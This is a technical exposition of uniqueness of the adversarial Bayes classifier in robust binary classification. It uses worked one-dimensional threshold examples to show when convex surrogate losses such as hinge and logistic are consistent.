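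Suppose instead that the curves have the same centre but different widths, and that the two classes have equal weights. If the standard deviation is 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class, the best robust classifier predicts +1 within 1.36 of the centre without an attack and within 2.35 for ε = 0.5. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that this classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every budget, so the hinge and logistic losses are consistent here.

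Uniqueness can also fail at every budget, even when the best ordinary classifier is unique. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with label +1 for 25% of the examples to the left of zero and 75% of those to the right. For ε = 0.2, any threshold leaves a strip of width 0.4 open to attack, which holds 20% of the data. If the strip contains zero, the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the remaining examples, and its robust error is 40%. Every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 is therefore optimal.

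Changing a threshold classifier at a single point can raise its robust error. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 to the right of 0.2 and also at the point 0, and −1 elsewhere. The adversary can now attack everything between −0.2 and 0.4, and the robust error rises to 47.5%. Minimising the hinge loss does not rule this classifier out. A function that is −1 to the left of the strip between −0.2 and 0.2, 0 inside it and 1 to its right reaches the smallest worst-case hinge risk, 0.8. Adding 1/n at the point 0 and subtracting 1/n elsewhere in the strip changes the risk by at most 1/n, but the sign of the resulting function gives the worse classifier.

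The phrase "up to degeneracy" allows for disagreements that don't affect the robust error. Suppose the negative examples, 10% of the data, are uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, the positive examples fill the rest of [−1, 1] evenly, and ε = 0.15. Predicting +1 everywhere is optimal, with a robust error of 10%. The learner can relabel any part of the strip from −0.1 to 0.1 without changing the robust error, because no positive example can reach the strip and the adversary can already move every negative example out of it. Convex losses are consistent in this example.

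The choice of labels in the strip does affect ordinary accuracy. Answering −1 throughout the strip lowers the error on unaltered inputs from 10% to 6%. (The paper's formula gives a reduction of 16 points, more than the share of negative examples in the data.)

All of these cases depend on the distribution of the attacked data. Frank shows that uniqueness up to degeneracy holds exactly when, under an optimal attack, the inputs at which both labels are equally likely have probability zero. At all other inputs, minimising even a convex loss pushes the score clearly above or below zero. Where the labels are equally likely, the convex loss is minimal at a score of zero, so tiny positive and negative scores can define a bad classifier while keeping the loss close to its minimum.

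It is unknown how often real data satisfy the condition. In one dimension, it sometimes fails only at isolated budgets. For one pair of sloping densities with unequal class weights, uniqueness fails only at ε = √1.5 − 1, about 0.22. Frank reports that this pattern is common when one class is more frequent than the other. But her method for finding all optimal robust classifiers works only in one dimension, and finding a general method for higher dimensions is an open problem. Her 2025 paper adds bounds on how fast the robust error approaches its optimum, including for convex losses when they are consistent.
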